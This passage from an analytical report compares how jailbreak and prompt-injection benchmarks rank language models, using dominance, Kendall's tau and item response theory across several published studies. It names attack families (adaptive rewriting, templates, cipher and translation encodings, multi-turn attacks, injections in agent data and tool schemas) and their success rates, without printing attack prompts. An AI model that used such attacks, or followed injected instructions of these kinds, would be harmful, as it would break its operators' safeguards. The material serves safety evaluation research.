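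Claude-4.5's position depends on which models are in the table. Deniz and colleagues also tested open models, including Qwen3.5-122B, which scored 98.00, 99.83 and 99.90. It is more robust than Claude-4.5 against every attack, although its lead against encodings is only 0.02 points. Adding it to the table would not change any of the 36 comparisons above.

### Conflicts smaller than sampling error

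GPT-5 leads Grok 4.1 by 37 points on PAIR, but the two models are unranked because Grok 4.1 leads by about 0.3 points on each of the other two tests. Gaps that small could easily be due to chance. The next table lists the 11 unranked pairs, with each model's leads in points. The last column shows whether a pair meets a stricter standard, that each model has at least one lead large enough to pass the usual 95% test.

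| Pair | Leads of the first model | Leads of the second model | Conflict passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Grok 4.1 | PAIR 37.00 | Jailbroken 0.28, Cipher 0.32 | No |
| GPT-5, Grok 4 | PAIR 52.00, Jailbroken 2.05 | Cipher 2.92 | Yes |
| GPT-5, Claude-3.5 | PAIR 34.00, Cipher 25.25 | Jailbroken 0.25 | No |
| Grok 4.1, Grok 4 | PAIR 15.00, Jailbroken 2.33 | Cipher 2.60 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, Claude-3.5 | Jailbroken 0.03, Cipher 25.57 | PAIR 3.00 | No |
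| Grok 4, Claude-3.5 | Cipher 28.17 | PAIR 18.00, Jailbroken 2.30 | Yes |
| Claude-3.5, Gemini 3 | PAIR 21.00, Jailbroken 4.17 | Cipher 24.60 | Yes |
| Claude-3.5, Grok 3 | PAIR 41.00, Jailbroken 30.66 | Cipher 2.12 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o | PAIR 6.11 | Jailbroken 1.08, Cipher 3.72 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 | PAIR 11.11, Jailbroken 14.72 | Cipher 12.54 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, Grok 3 | PAIR 5.00, Jailbroken 15.80 | Cipher 8.82 | Yes |

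These answers require the number of goals, which has to be partly inferred. Deniz and colleagues report a single count, 522, for all three jailbreak tests. That count can't be right for PAIR, because eight of the nine PAIR scores are whole percentages and the other, 11.11, is 11 out of 99. PAIR probably used about 100 goals. For Cipher, one failure in 522 would lower the score by 0.19 points, but Claude-4.5 is only 0.12 points short of 100, so that test must have sent more than one prompt per goal. The last column assumes 100 goals for PAIR and 522 for each of the other tests. It also assumes the two models' results are independent, because the published scores don't show which goals each model failed on. Counting each template or cipher as a separate set of goals would shrink the standard errors but change none of the 11 answers.

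In all six conflicts that pass the test, the model that does better against encodings does worse against both templates and adaptive rewriting. Results for PAIR and Jailbroken never conflict by more than chance could explain. The other five pairs are undecided only because of small gaps. Four of them have a clear leader once those gaps are set aside, but DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o are too close to rank.

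Chance can also make one model appear to dominate another when it doesn't. Claude-4.5's dominance over Grok 4 depends on a 0.16-point lead on Cipher, which is less than one goal in 522. In 17 of the 25 ranked pairs, the gap in every column passes the 95% test under the same assumptions. The other eight include Claude-4.5's leads over the four models ranked next to it.

Small gaps are also unreliable because a different choice of test items may reverse them. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models on items that had shown little bias towards any family of models, while keeping the same mix of topics and difficulty. Among pairs of models from different families that had started within one percentage point of each other, between 30.9% and 47.1% changed order in four of five benchmarks. The open pairs that rest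 on a quarter of a point should therefore not count as real disagreements between attacks.

### What happens when the table grows

Three attacks are very few, but adding more can't settle a pair of models on which two attacks already disagree. If model A dominates model B, it will still do so after a new attack is added unless that attack favours B, in which case neither dominates the other. The new attack can't make B dominate A, because B is still behind on an earlier attack. A new attack can settle only pairs with identical scores on every earlier one.

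In the aiXamine table, PAIR alone ranks all 36 pairs of models. Requiring the same order under Cipher leaves 26 pairs ranked, and adding Jailbroken leaves 25, because it reverses the order of GPT-5 and Claude-3.5 by a quarter of a point. Foster and colleagues give a general upper limit of (1 + tau) ÷ 2 on the share of pairs that dominance can rank when there are no ties, where tau is Kendall's tau for the two attacks that agree least. PAIR and Cipher have a tau of 0.44, which gives a limit of 26 pairs.

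The share of pairs that dominance ranks can fall steeply as components are added. Foster and colleagues examined versions of an index of countries' environmental performance with two, six and ten components, all built from the same data. Dominance ranked 47.4% of pairs with two components, 4.2% with six and 1.5% with ten. The share fell because the components disagreed, since adding an exact copy of a component changes nothing. Dominance might therefore rank nearly every pair of models on a benchmark with ten close variants of one template, but few pairs on a benchmark with three very different attacks. The 25 ranked pairs in aiXamine depend on the choice of three attacks as well as on the nine models.

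Sampling error can also hide strict dominance. Suppose A is truly more robust than B against each of 20 attacks, and each test independently has a 95% chance of showing this. All 20 tests will put A ahead only 36% of the time. Strict dominance is therefore a poor requirement for a large table, even when the models' true robustness follows the same order against every attack.

### Near-dominance and tiers

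A weaker claim is that one model scores higher than another under every set of weights within agreed limits. Seth and McGillivray study country rankings in this way, where people agree only on the smallest and largest weight each component may have. Among the language models, GPT-5 scores higher than Grok 4.1 under every set of weights that gives PAIR at least 1%. If each of the three attacks must have at least 10% of the weight, 30 of the 36 pairs have a fixed order, and a 25% minimum raises the number to 33. In the Human Development Index, a 25% minimum for each component raises the share of fixed pairs from 69.8% to 91.8%. The resulting order is consistent, because if A beats B and B beats C under all the permitted weights, A also beats C. But whoever sets the minimum has to justify it, and a buyer whose users will never face one of the attacks has no reason to accept it.

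Another approach is to ignore small gaps. One could say that A nearly dominates B if A is never more than 3 points behind and is more than 3 points ahead against at least one attack. This sounds harmless but can produce a circle:

| Model | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 94 | 92 | 90 |
| Y | 90 | 94 | 92 |
| Z | 92 | 90 | 94 |

Near-dominance can form a circle, in which X nearly dominates Y, Y nearly dominates Z, and Z nearly dominates X. Ignoring gaps that fail a significance test can also produce circles. It is reasonable to call a particular conflict too small to matter, as with GPT-5 and Grok 4.1, but a whole ranking built this way needs a check for circles.

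Jansen and colleagues compare classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, over many data sets, which they treat as a random sample of the data sets that matter. The simplest form of their method, applied to jailbreaks, would treat the attacks as a sample. A would then rank above B if, for every score t, A reached t against at least as large a share of attacks as B did. This is first-order stochastic dominance, which is equivalent to A's expected value of u(score) being at least as high as B's for every increasing function u. Their generalized version handles several measures of quality at once. It can also use the size of some differences, which rules out some functions u and so ranks more pairs. A threshold δ rules out functions that give too little value to an improvement, and raising δ can rank still more pairs. The method leaves a pair unranked when neither model does at least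 as well as the other under all the remaining functions.

In the aiXamine table, the simple version ranks one extra pair, Claude-3.5 and Grok 3. From highest to lowest, Claude-3.5 scores 99.07, 71.55 and 41.00, and Grok 3 scores 73.67, 68.41 and 0.00, so Claude-3.5 is ahead at each position. However, this compares Claude-3.5's score against encodings with Grok 3's score against templates. Jansen and colleagues require scores to be comparable across data sets. It is hard to defend treating them as comparable here, because the nine scores range from 0 to 96 on PAIR and from 68 to almost 100 on Jailbroken.

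Tiers are a weaker claim than a full ranking because they leave the order within each tier open. Eight of the nine models fall into four tiers, with every model dominating all the models in lower tiers: Claude-4.5; then GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4; then Gemini 3; then DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Grok 3. Claude-3.5 doesn't fit because it is strong against templates and weak against encodings, which leaves it unranked against all three models in the second tier, Gemini 3 in the third and Grok 3 in the fourth. Including it would mean either merging most of the tiers or claiming an order that dominance doesn't support.

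Tiers based on statistical uncertainty also depend on how much of that uncertainty they account for. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) groups models by their ranges of plausible ranks. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, the top tier has 13 models when the ranges cover 80% of the plausible ranks and 29 when they cover 99%.

A publisher could list the models that no other model dominates instead of ranking them. This makes a benchmark easier to game, because a new model can join the list by doing well under any one set of weights. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tested this on four benchmarks of general ability. They submitted thousands of systems that sent each question to one of two existing models at random, then used the published feedback to build a final system. When the benchmark revealed the scores of every system that no earlier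 one dominated, in 95% of trials the final system came first on the test questions but not on fresh ones. When it revealed only average scores that set a new record, this happened in 49% of trials. These were deliberate attempts to exploit the feedback, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect.

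## How far rankings agree from one attack to another

Dominance left 11 of the 36 pairs of models in aiXamine's table unranked, but that count doesn't show how closely the attacks agree. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two attacks' rankings.

### Templates, encodings and adaptive rewriting

For the nine models in that table, PAIR (adaptive rewriting) and Jailbroken (fixed templates) disagree on four pairs. Against PAIR, GPT-5 beats both Claude-3.5 and Grok 4.1, Claude-3.5 beats Grok 4.1, and DeepSeek-R1 beats GPT-4o. Jailbroken reverses all four and keeps the other 32 pairs in the same order, so

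tau = (32 − 4) ÷ 36 = 0.78.

Jailbroken and PAIR put 89% of model pairs in the same order. Jailbroken and Cipher (encodings) agree on 78% and disagree on eight pairs, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.56. PAIR and Cipher agree on 72% and disagree on ten pairs, which gives a tau of 0.44.

Nine models are a small sample. If two attacks had nothing in common, tau for n models would average zero, with a standard deviation of

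SD = √( 2(2n + 5) ÷ 9n(n − 1) ),

which is 0.27 for nine models. A tau of 0.44 is less than two standard deviations from zero, so PAIR and Cipher might agree this well by luck. Deniz and colleagues also published scores for 11 open models. With all 20 models, the three taus are 0.80, 0.49 and 0.55, and the standard deviation falls to 0.16. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, although five of the 20 models belong to one family (Qwen3.5) and so aren't really independent.

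These positive correlations seem to contradict Deniz and colleagues' conclusion that resisting one style of jailbreak offers almost no guarantee of resisting another. They based this on how much a model's scores vary between the categories within a test. Jailbreak robustness was the most uneven of the nine groups of tests on their platform. The standard deviation across categories averaged 17.8 points, and the gap between a model's best and worst category averaged 47.0 points, compared with 13.6 for the most even group, which measures how well models cope with unusual writing styles.

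A large gap between categories doesn't show whether the order of the models changes, since tau stays the same when every model loses the same number of points. The conclusion is right about levels of robustness, because a high score against templates doesn't guarantee a high score against PAIR. Phi-4 scores 96.38 against templates but 10 against PAIR, while Qwen3.5-27B scores 99.72 and 99. The conclusion is too strong as a claim about order, since the model that does better against templates also does better against PAIR in about nine pairs of models out of ten.

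In this sample, the models that resisted PAIR, the hardest of the three attacks, also resisted the other two. Nine of the 20 models score above 70 on PAIR, and all nine score above 98 on Jailbroken and above 87 on Cipher.

### Thirteen attacks on ten models

Three attacks give only three pairwise correlations. Xu and colleagues' Security Cube framework includes a much larger table, covering 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. They took their goals from HarmBench, which dates from early 2024. The success rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that each attack was tested on each model with about 200 goals.

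Ten of the 13 attacks produce no ties between models. Across the 45 pairs of these attacks, tau averages 0.32 and ranges from −0.02 to 0.60. On average, two attacks therefore put about 66% of model pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected if the attacks were unrelated. Only six of the 45 pairs of models keep the same order under all 13 attacks, and o1-mini is the more robust model in five of those six.

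The next table shows how much each model's place in the ranking changes from one attack to another. Places run from 1 (most robust) to 10 and cover only the ten attacks without ties, while the average success rate covers all 13 attacks.

| Model | Average ASR (%) | Best place | Worst place |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 16.8 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6 | 1 | 7 |
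| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1 | 1 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.2 | 2 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6 | 5 | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8 | 4 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.9 | 3 | 10 |

GPT-3.5's rank changes the most. It is the least robust model against three of the attacks but the second most robust against a cipher attack, which succeeds against it on 9.5% of goals. Claude 3.7 ranks eighth against the same cipher attack and fifth or higher against the other nine attacks. An attack that disguises requests as ordinary tasks never succeeded against Qwen2.5-Max, but one that builds up over a conversation succeeded 73% of the time.

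The cipher attack's ranking agrees least with the others, with an average tau of 0.13. The other nine rankings have an average tau of 0.37 among themselves, so removing the cipher attack raises agreement only a little, and most of the disagreement is spread across the other attacks.

### Why encodings give a different order

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks on nine older models and found that most attacks that obscure the wording of a request worked best on the most capable models, such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. They suggest this is because these models can read encoded text or a language with little training data, while weaker models often can't. A model that can't read a request won't answer it, so the test counts it as robust.

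Twelve of the attacks ran on all nine models. The Kendall's tau values for four of them (tau-b where there are ties) show how much the agreement between rankings depends on the type of attack.

| | Persona template | PAIR | Translation | Mixed encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona template | – | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| PAIR | 0.57 | – | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Translation | 0.17 | 0.06 | – | 0.72 |
| Mixed encoding | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.72 | – |

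The template and PAIR produce fairly similar rankings, as do the two attacks that obscure the wording, but the rankings from these two kinds of attack agree little with each other. GPT-4 is among the three most robust models against two of the attacks that use ready-made templates, but among the two least robust against translation and both encodings in the study. PaLM 2 is the most robust against translation and the mixed encoding, but seventh against PAIR.

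Two features of the data support the explanation based on reading ability. First, obscuring a request made most models less likely to answer it. On average, the nine models answered 42% of the unaltered questions, but only 30% of the translated ones and 28% of those in the mixed encoding. Second, the benchmark's 160 questions include some that aren't clearly harmful, so these columns partly measure whether a model understood an acceptable question, which has little to do with safety.

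Very similar attacks can produce almost identical rankings. One of the 17 attacks uses a specially trained model to produce new jailbreak prompts from human-written ones. Its ranking reverses no pair of models from the persona template's ranking, and tau-b is 0.97 rather than 1 only because the template's ranking has two ties. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) similarly reports that variants of a benchmark, built by the same method with changes to the set-up, ranked ten models much as the original did. High agreement of this kind shows that a test is stable, but it is weak evidence of how models would rank under attacks of another type.

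### From direct requests to jailbreaks

Many developers first measure how often a model answers harmful requests that nobody has altered. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, compared this with results under attack for 18 models, and reported that jailbreaks substantially reshuffled the safety ranking. The published rates imply 300 requests, which the team sent once directly and once under each of five attacks. These are the results for ten of the models:

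| Model | Direct ASR (%) | Place | ASR under attack (%) | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.00 | joint 1 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | joint 1 | 4.33 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33 | joint 4 | 9.60 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.33 | joint 4 | 11.07 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.33 | joint 10 | 30.47 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | joint 12 | 0.27 | 2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.00 | 15 | 2.40 | 6 |
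| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 3.33 | 16 | 1.73 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.33 | 17 | 33.07 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67 | 18 | 45.33 | 18 |

Across all 18 models, tau-b between the two rankings is 0.20. Much of the reshuffling occurred because the direct requests were too easy to refuse. Sixteen of the 18 models answered at most ten of the 300, so one or two requests could move a model several places. Some reversals are still too large to be chance. Qwen3-Max answered one direct request and Gemini 3 Flash answered ten, but under attack Qwen3-Max failed more than six times as often as Gemini 3 Flash.

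Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all failed less often under attack than when asked directly. Chu and colleagues found the same for some kinds of request on Llama 3.1, and suggest that the model's safeguards react to the jailbreak text as well as to the question inside it. Well-known attacks can therefore make a harmful request easier to spot. However, all 39 models that MLCommons tested did worse under attack than on its ordinary safety rating.

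Tong and colleagues repeated the comparison with scientific requests on 13 models, and the rankings for direct requests and for requests under attack tended to run in opposite directions (tau = −0.49). The models answered between 23% and 29% of the direct requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 24.77% to 1.64% under attack. Many of the direct requests probably looked like ordinary science, in which case the direct test mainly measured how willing a model was to answer borderline questions. In both comparisons, the published rates combine the five attacks, so they can't show how far the rankings agree from one attack to another.

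### Single prompts and conversations

Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026), which covers 15 models, points out that several widely used safety benchmarks send only one prompt per test and argues that this understates the risk from persistent attackers. *MultiBreak* (2026) provides good evidence that conversations succeed more often than single prompts. It compared the two in pursuit of the same harmful aims and also found that extra turns helped. But higher success rates don't by themselves change how the models rank.

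The clearest evidence that rankings change with the format comes from an older paper, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), which presented the same attacks as single prompts and as conversations. The average success rates were close, at 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for conversations, but models differed in which format they resisted better. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, but a third of those that worked as a single prompt failed as a conversation. These figures imply that if single prompts had succeeded equally often against both models, conversations would have succeeded about 2.4 times as often against Opus as against GPT-3.5.

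The conversational attack in the Security Cube table is less unusual. Its average tau with the other nine attacks is 0.32, the same as the average for the whole table, so its ranking agrees with those from single-prompt attacks about as well as they agree with one another. One attack can't represent all conversational attacks, though. Another problem is that studies comparing multi-turn attacks often allow one attack more turns or more fresh starts than another, as *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes.

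Cisco proposes a manual review of any model whose success rates in different testing regimes are more than 15 points apart. This is a sensible check on a single model, but it does not show whether the ranking changes between regimes. Two models can swap places when each model's rates differ by only five points, or stay in order when they differ by thirty.

### Agents and other kinds of test

Agreement can be lower still for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. The usual attack on them is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared injections in an agent's data with injections in the schemas that describe its tools. Between the two rankings, 35 of the 78 pairs among 13 models changed order, which gives a tau of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for the share of reversed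 pairs runs from 39.7% to 52.6%. This includes the 50% expected from unrelated rankings, so the two may be unrelated.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. The result was 0.10, lower than the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would give on average. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, with risk scores of 0.04 and 0.06 out of 1, but had the worst possible score on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo. The benchmarks cover different dangers, including prompt injection and misconduct in pursuit of a target, so low agreement is less surprising here than it would be between rankings from two jailbreaks.

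Two tests can have a low tau even when they measure the same thing. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), two cybersecurity benchmarks ranked the same ten models on rating the severity of software flaws and on identifying attackers. Tau-b was 0.29 for the first skill and 0.24 for the second. The study links the disagreement to differences in how the benchmarks extract and score answers. Jailbreak tests from two laboratories could disagree for the same reason, even if their attacks were identical.

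### The ends and the middle of a ranking

In the Security Cube results, the average tau of 0.32 arises mostly because attacks agree well about some pairs of models and hardly at all about others, rather than weakly about every pair. Three of the ten models (o1-mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0) have average attack success rates below 25%, and the other seven are above 35%.

| Pairs of models | Number | Share in the same order under two attacks | Tau |
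|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three and one of the seven | 21 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Both among the seven | 21 | 54% | 0.09 |
| Both among the three | 3 | 51% | 0.02 |

The attacks mostly agree on which models are strong, but they agree on the order within each group only slightly more often than chance. Some of this contrast comes from the method, because sorting models by their average results makes the groups look more distinct than they are. But the same pattern appears elsewhere. In the ForesightSafety Bench results, one model is at the top of both rankings and two are at the bottom of both. Removing these three lowers tau-b from 0.20 for all 18 models to −0.16 for the other 15. Timm and colleagues also found that random and expert-guided searches separated the same vulnerable models from the same resistant ones.

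The choice of models can therefore raise or lower a correlation without any change in the attacks. Suppose a tester picks five strong models and five weak ones, and two attacks both rank every strong model above every weak one but order the models within each group at random. The two rankings will agree on all 25 pairs of a strong and a weak model, and on about half of the other 20 pairs. The expected tau is (35 − 10) ÷ 45 = 0.56, although the order of the strong models under one attack doesn't predict their order under the other. If the tester drops the weak models, the expected tau is zero.

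Saturated tests lower the correlation between rankings. When nearly every model scores close to 100, the order depends on a handful of goals, and a good test will rank the models differently. PAIR and Jailbroken order four pairs of models differently, and three of those pairs are among GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Claude-3.5, whose Jailbroken scores are within 0.3 points of one another. Treating those three scores as tied raises the correlation from 0.78 to 0.90 (tau-b). This problem is likely to grow as models improve. *OpenRT* (2026) found that static attacks were becoming less effective than adaptive ones, which makes it harder for a static test to separate the best models.

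Six of aiXamine's 20 models (Claude-4.5 and the five from the Qwen3.5 family) score at least 96 on all three attacks. Among these six, tau-b is 0.45 between PAIR and Jailbroken, −0.15 between PAIR and Cipher, and −0.33 between Jailbroken and Cipher. With so few models and such small gaps, none of these figures is distinguishable from zero. The three attacks clearly separate the six from a model like GPT-4o, but they don't rank the six reliably enough to help buyers choose among them.

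## Whether a single robustness trait explains the results

In these tables, mostly the same models are weak or strong across attacks, but the order within each group varies much more. A single robustness trait measured with a lot of noise would produce this pattern, and so would several traits that tend to rise together. The difference matters for a leaderboard because more testing will eventually reveal the order of the models if there is one trait, but there may be no single order to find if there are several.

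Exam boards have a similar problem when they reduce hundreds of answers to one mark. One of their main tools is item response theory (IRT), which researchers have also applied to safety tests of language models.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

IRT gives each answer a probability that depends on the test-taker's ability and on the question, or item. In a safety test, the test-takers are language models, the items are prompts, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. Most of the safety studies use the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL. As Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the probability that model m responds safely to item j is

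P(m, j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a_j × (θ_m − b_j))).

Here θ_m is the model's ability, meaning its robustness. The item's difficulty, b_j, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of responding safely. Its discrimination, a_j, is how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. Analysts can't observe these quantities directly, so they estimate them all together from a table of passes and failures.

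The next table gives the chance of a safe response for three invented models and three invented items.

| Model's ability | Item 1 (a = 1, b = 0) | Item 2 (a = 1, b = 1.5) | Item 3 (a = 2, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 50% | 18% | 27% |
| θ = 1 | 73% | 38% | 73% |
| θ = 2 | 88% | 62% | 95% |

Items 1 and 2 have equal discrimination, so their curves never cross. The log-odds, ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), equal a × (θ − b) in this statistical model. If two items have the same a, their log-odds differ by a × (b₂ − b₁) at every ability level, so the item that is harder for one language model is harder for all. Items 1 and 3 have different discriminations, and their curves cross at θ = 1. Item 3 is harder than item 1 for the weakest language model but easier for the strongest.

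Every item puts the models in the same order despite the crossing, because the chance of a safe response rises down every column, as it must whenever discrimination is positive. Unequal discrimination changes which of two attacks works better on a given model, so a list of attacks from most to least effective can differ between models even if the models differ in only one trait.

Under the Rasch model, two language models that pass the same number of items get the same ability estimate. Under the 2PL, the estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations a_j of the items passed, so passing a more discriminating item counts for more. Ranking by estimated ability can therefore give a different order than ranking by raw score.

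An attack's expected robustness score is 100 times the average of these probabilities over its goals, so it also rises with ability. If models differed in only one trait, every attack would rank them in the same order, apart from chance. But in the aiXamine table, Grok 4 scores higher than Claude-3.5 against encodings and lower against adaptive rewriting, and both differences are larger than chance would explain. So one trait can't fully explain the results for those three attacks, though it could still be most of the explanation.

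These statistical models also assume that once a language model's ability is known, its response to one item gives no further information about its response to another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this assumption can fail even if the language model has no memory of earlier items, because two items may depend on another shared factor. Fifty requests in the same cipher would be an extreme case, since they all depend on whether the language model can read the cipher.

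### One trait for each benchmark

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate one-trait 2PL to each of six safety benchmarks, using between 29 and 82 models. To shorten the tests, it followed a method that *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) developed for tests of general ability. On every benchmark, the estimated abilities ranked the models almost exactly as the raw scores did. Spearman's correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, was between 0.97 and 1.00.

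This is only weak evidence for a single trait, because the ability estimate and the raw score would usually agree closely even if half the items measured one thing and half another. The ability estimate depends on a weighted count of the items passed, with only positive weights, and the raw score is an unweighted count of the same passes. Spagliardi and colleagues also checked that the fitted model reproduced the share of language models passing each item, with a typical error of at most 4 points. This is weak evidence too, because each item has its own difficulty parameter, which can match that share whether or not there is one trait.

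Ability estimates reportedly separate models whose raw scores are close to the maximum. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models score above 95%, while their abilities range from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread comes from the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 100%. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% are only 4 points apart, but their log-odds are 3.1 and 6.9. The estimates are also less certain near the maximum, because the information in an item is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's probability of passing it. An item that a model passes 99% of the time gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as one that it passes half the time. IRT therefore can't reliably rank the best models using a test that they nearly always pass.

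A more demanding check used ten models left out of the fitting. On AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark of 5,694 prompts, choosing six prompts for each model gave a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking. On SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions, the same method reached only 0.82 after 3,000 questions, while a random selection of that size reached 0.97. This could be because the most discriminating questions cover only part of what the whole benchmark measures, but the study did not test this explanation. Spagliardi and colleagues say that safety may not be a single trait, since a model might resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

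### HarmBench with one trait and with three

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested directly for a single robustness trait. They used 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench items from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. Three other sets of harmful requests on the leaderboard were too easy, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. On HarmBench, they counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top mark, and the average pass rate was 67%.

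They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several IRT models to the rest, and used each model to predict the hidden ones. Their main measure was log-loss (lower is better), the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the actual outcome. The three-trait versions have one trait for each type of request: 199 direct requests, 99 with a longer context, and 100 for copyrighted text. The seven-trait version divides the items by subject.

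| Fitted model | Traits | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 |
| 3PL (adds a minimum chance of passing) | 1 | 0.322 |
| Rasch | 3 | 0.263 |
| 2PL | 3 | 0.258 |
| 2PL | 7 | 0.255 |

A three-trait model outperformed the best one-trait model, scoring 0.258 versus 0.322 (lower is better), and did so in all five random splits of the data. Stewart and colleagues conclude that HarmBench scores do not measure a single tendency to refuse harmful requests.

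The best one-trait model has a log-loss of 0.322, which means it typically assigns the actual outcome a probability of 72%. The three-trait model's log-loss of 0.258 corresponds to 77%, and a prediction based only on the overall pass rate would have a log-loss of about 0.63, or 53%. One trait therefore achieves roughly five-sixths of the improvement in log-loss that three traits do, although part of that comes from accounting for how hard each item is. A single trait does not fully explain these responses, but it is a useful approximation.

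The figure for the one-trait 2PL looks suspicious. This model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the visible responses at least as well, but the paper's other statistics imply that it fitted them worse. Its predictions are also much worse. The fitting procedure probably failed to find good parameter values. Comparing the one-trait and three-trait Rasch models avoids this problem, and the gain from using three traits is just as large, from 0.330 to 0.263.

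Much of the gain seems to come from the copyright items. As Stewart and colleagues say, whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorized in training. When they removed those items, log-loss was 0.293 with one trait and 0.278 with two. The two-trait model still had lower log-loss in all five splits, but the one-trait figure again comes from the 2PL, so poor fitting may account for some of the remaining gap. In the three-trait model, the abilities for direct requests and for requests with context correlated at 0.785, while the copyright ability correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603.

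The team also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar estimated abilities. If a single trait explained the results, the developer wouldn't affect how these models performed on each item, but the two groups differed on 13 items. When the team estimated ability separately for each type of request, the groups differed on only one. This suggests that the developers' models have different strengths, which a single score doesn't show. The evidence is limited because there were only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic ones, and because separate estimates can mask a real difference between developers.

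Spagliardi and colleagues, whose HarmBench data also came from HELM Safety, showed that one number can reproduce the ranking by total score. This is compatible with Stewart and colleagues' finding that one number doesn't fully predict which items a model will pass. For example, a test might have 300 harmful requests and 100 copyright requests. If model A passes 270 of the harmful requests and 30 of the copyright requests, and model B passes 210 and 90, both total 300 and a ranking by total score correctly ties them. But A refuses 90% of the harmful requests and B only 70%, so the tie would mislead a buyer who cares about whether a model helps with dangerous requests.

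Neither study establishes whether a single trait explains robustness to jailbreaks, because these HarmBench items are not optimized attacks. Robustness across different attacks could depend on more traits than performance on these items does.

### Other tests of a common factor

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each of eight benchmarks, then used factor analysis to look for a few common factors behind the correlations between benchmarks. Across 134 models, one factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. One factor was unlikely to be enough, because the benchmarks included a test of truthfulness and a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful.

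Their results on refusal are more relevant. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. A benchmark of harmful requests in unusual literary styles belonged to the same factor, which is some evidence that a common trait extends beyond plain requests. But HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both had correlations of about −0.7 with the test of answering harmless requests. The trait they share is therefore partly a general tendency to refuse, and a model could rise in a ranking based on it by refusing more requests of every kind.

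The third factor grouped a benchmark of harmful requests with one about health, though the two seem to have little in common. They were the only two of the eight benchmarks judged by string matching, so this factor may partly reflect judge error.

Reliable item estimates also require far more than the ten or twenty models that jailbreak studies usually include. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, the 25 HarmBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other. Adding statistical assumptions that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised this figure to 76%.

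*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that safety is one trait. The study gave 61 model configurations harmful requests in ten languages and collected ten responses to each. To test for a common factor, it divided the variation explained by the largest factor by the variation explained by the second-largest. The ratio was 7.37, well above the conventional minimum of 3, but only 3.31 on a second set of requests. The 61 configurations are 16 models run at up to four randomness settings, so they provide less independent evidence than 61 separate models would.

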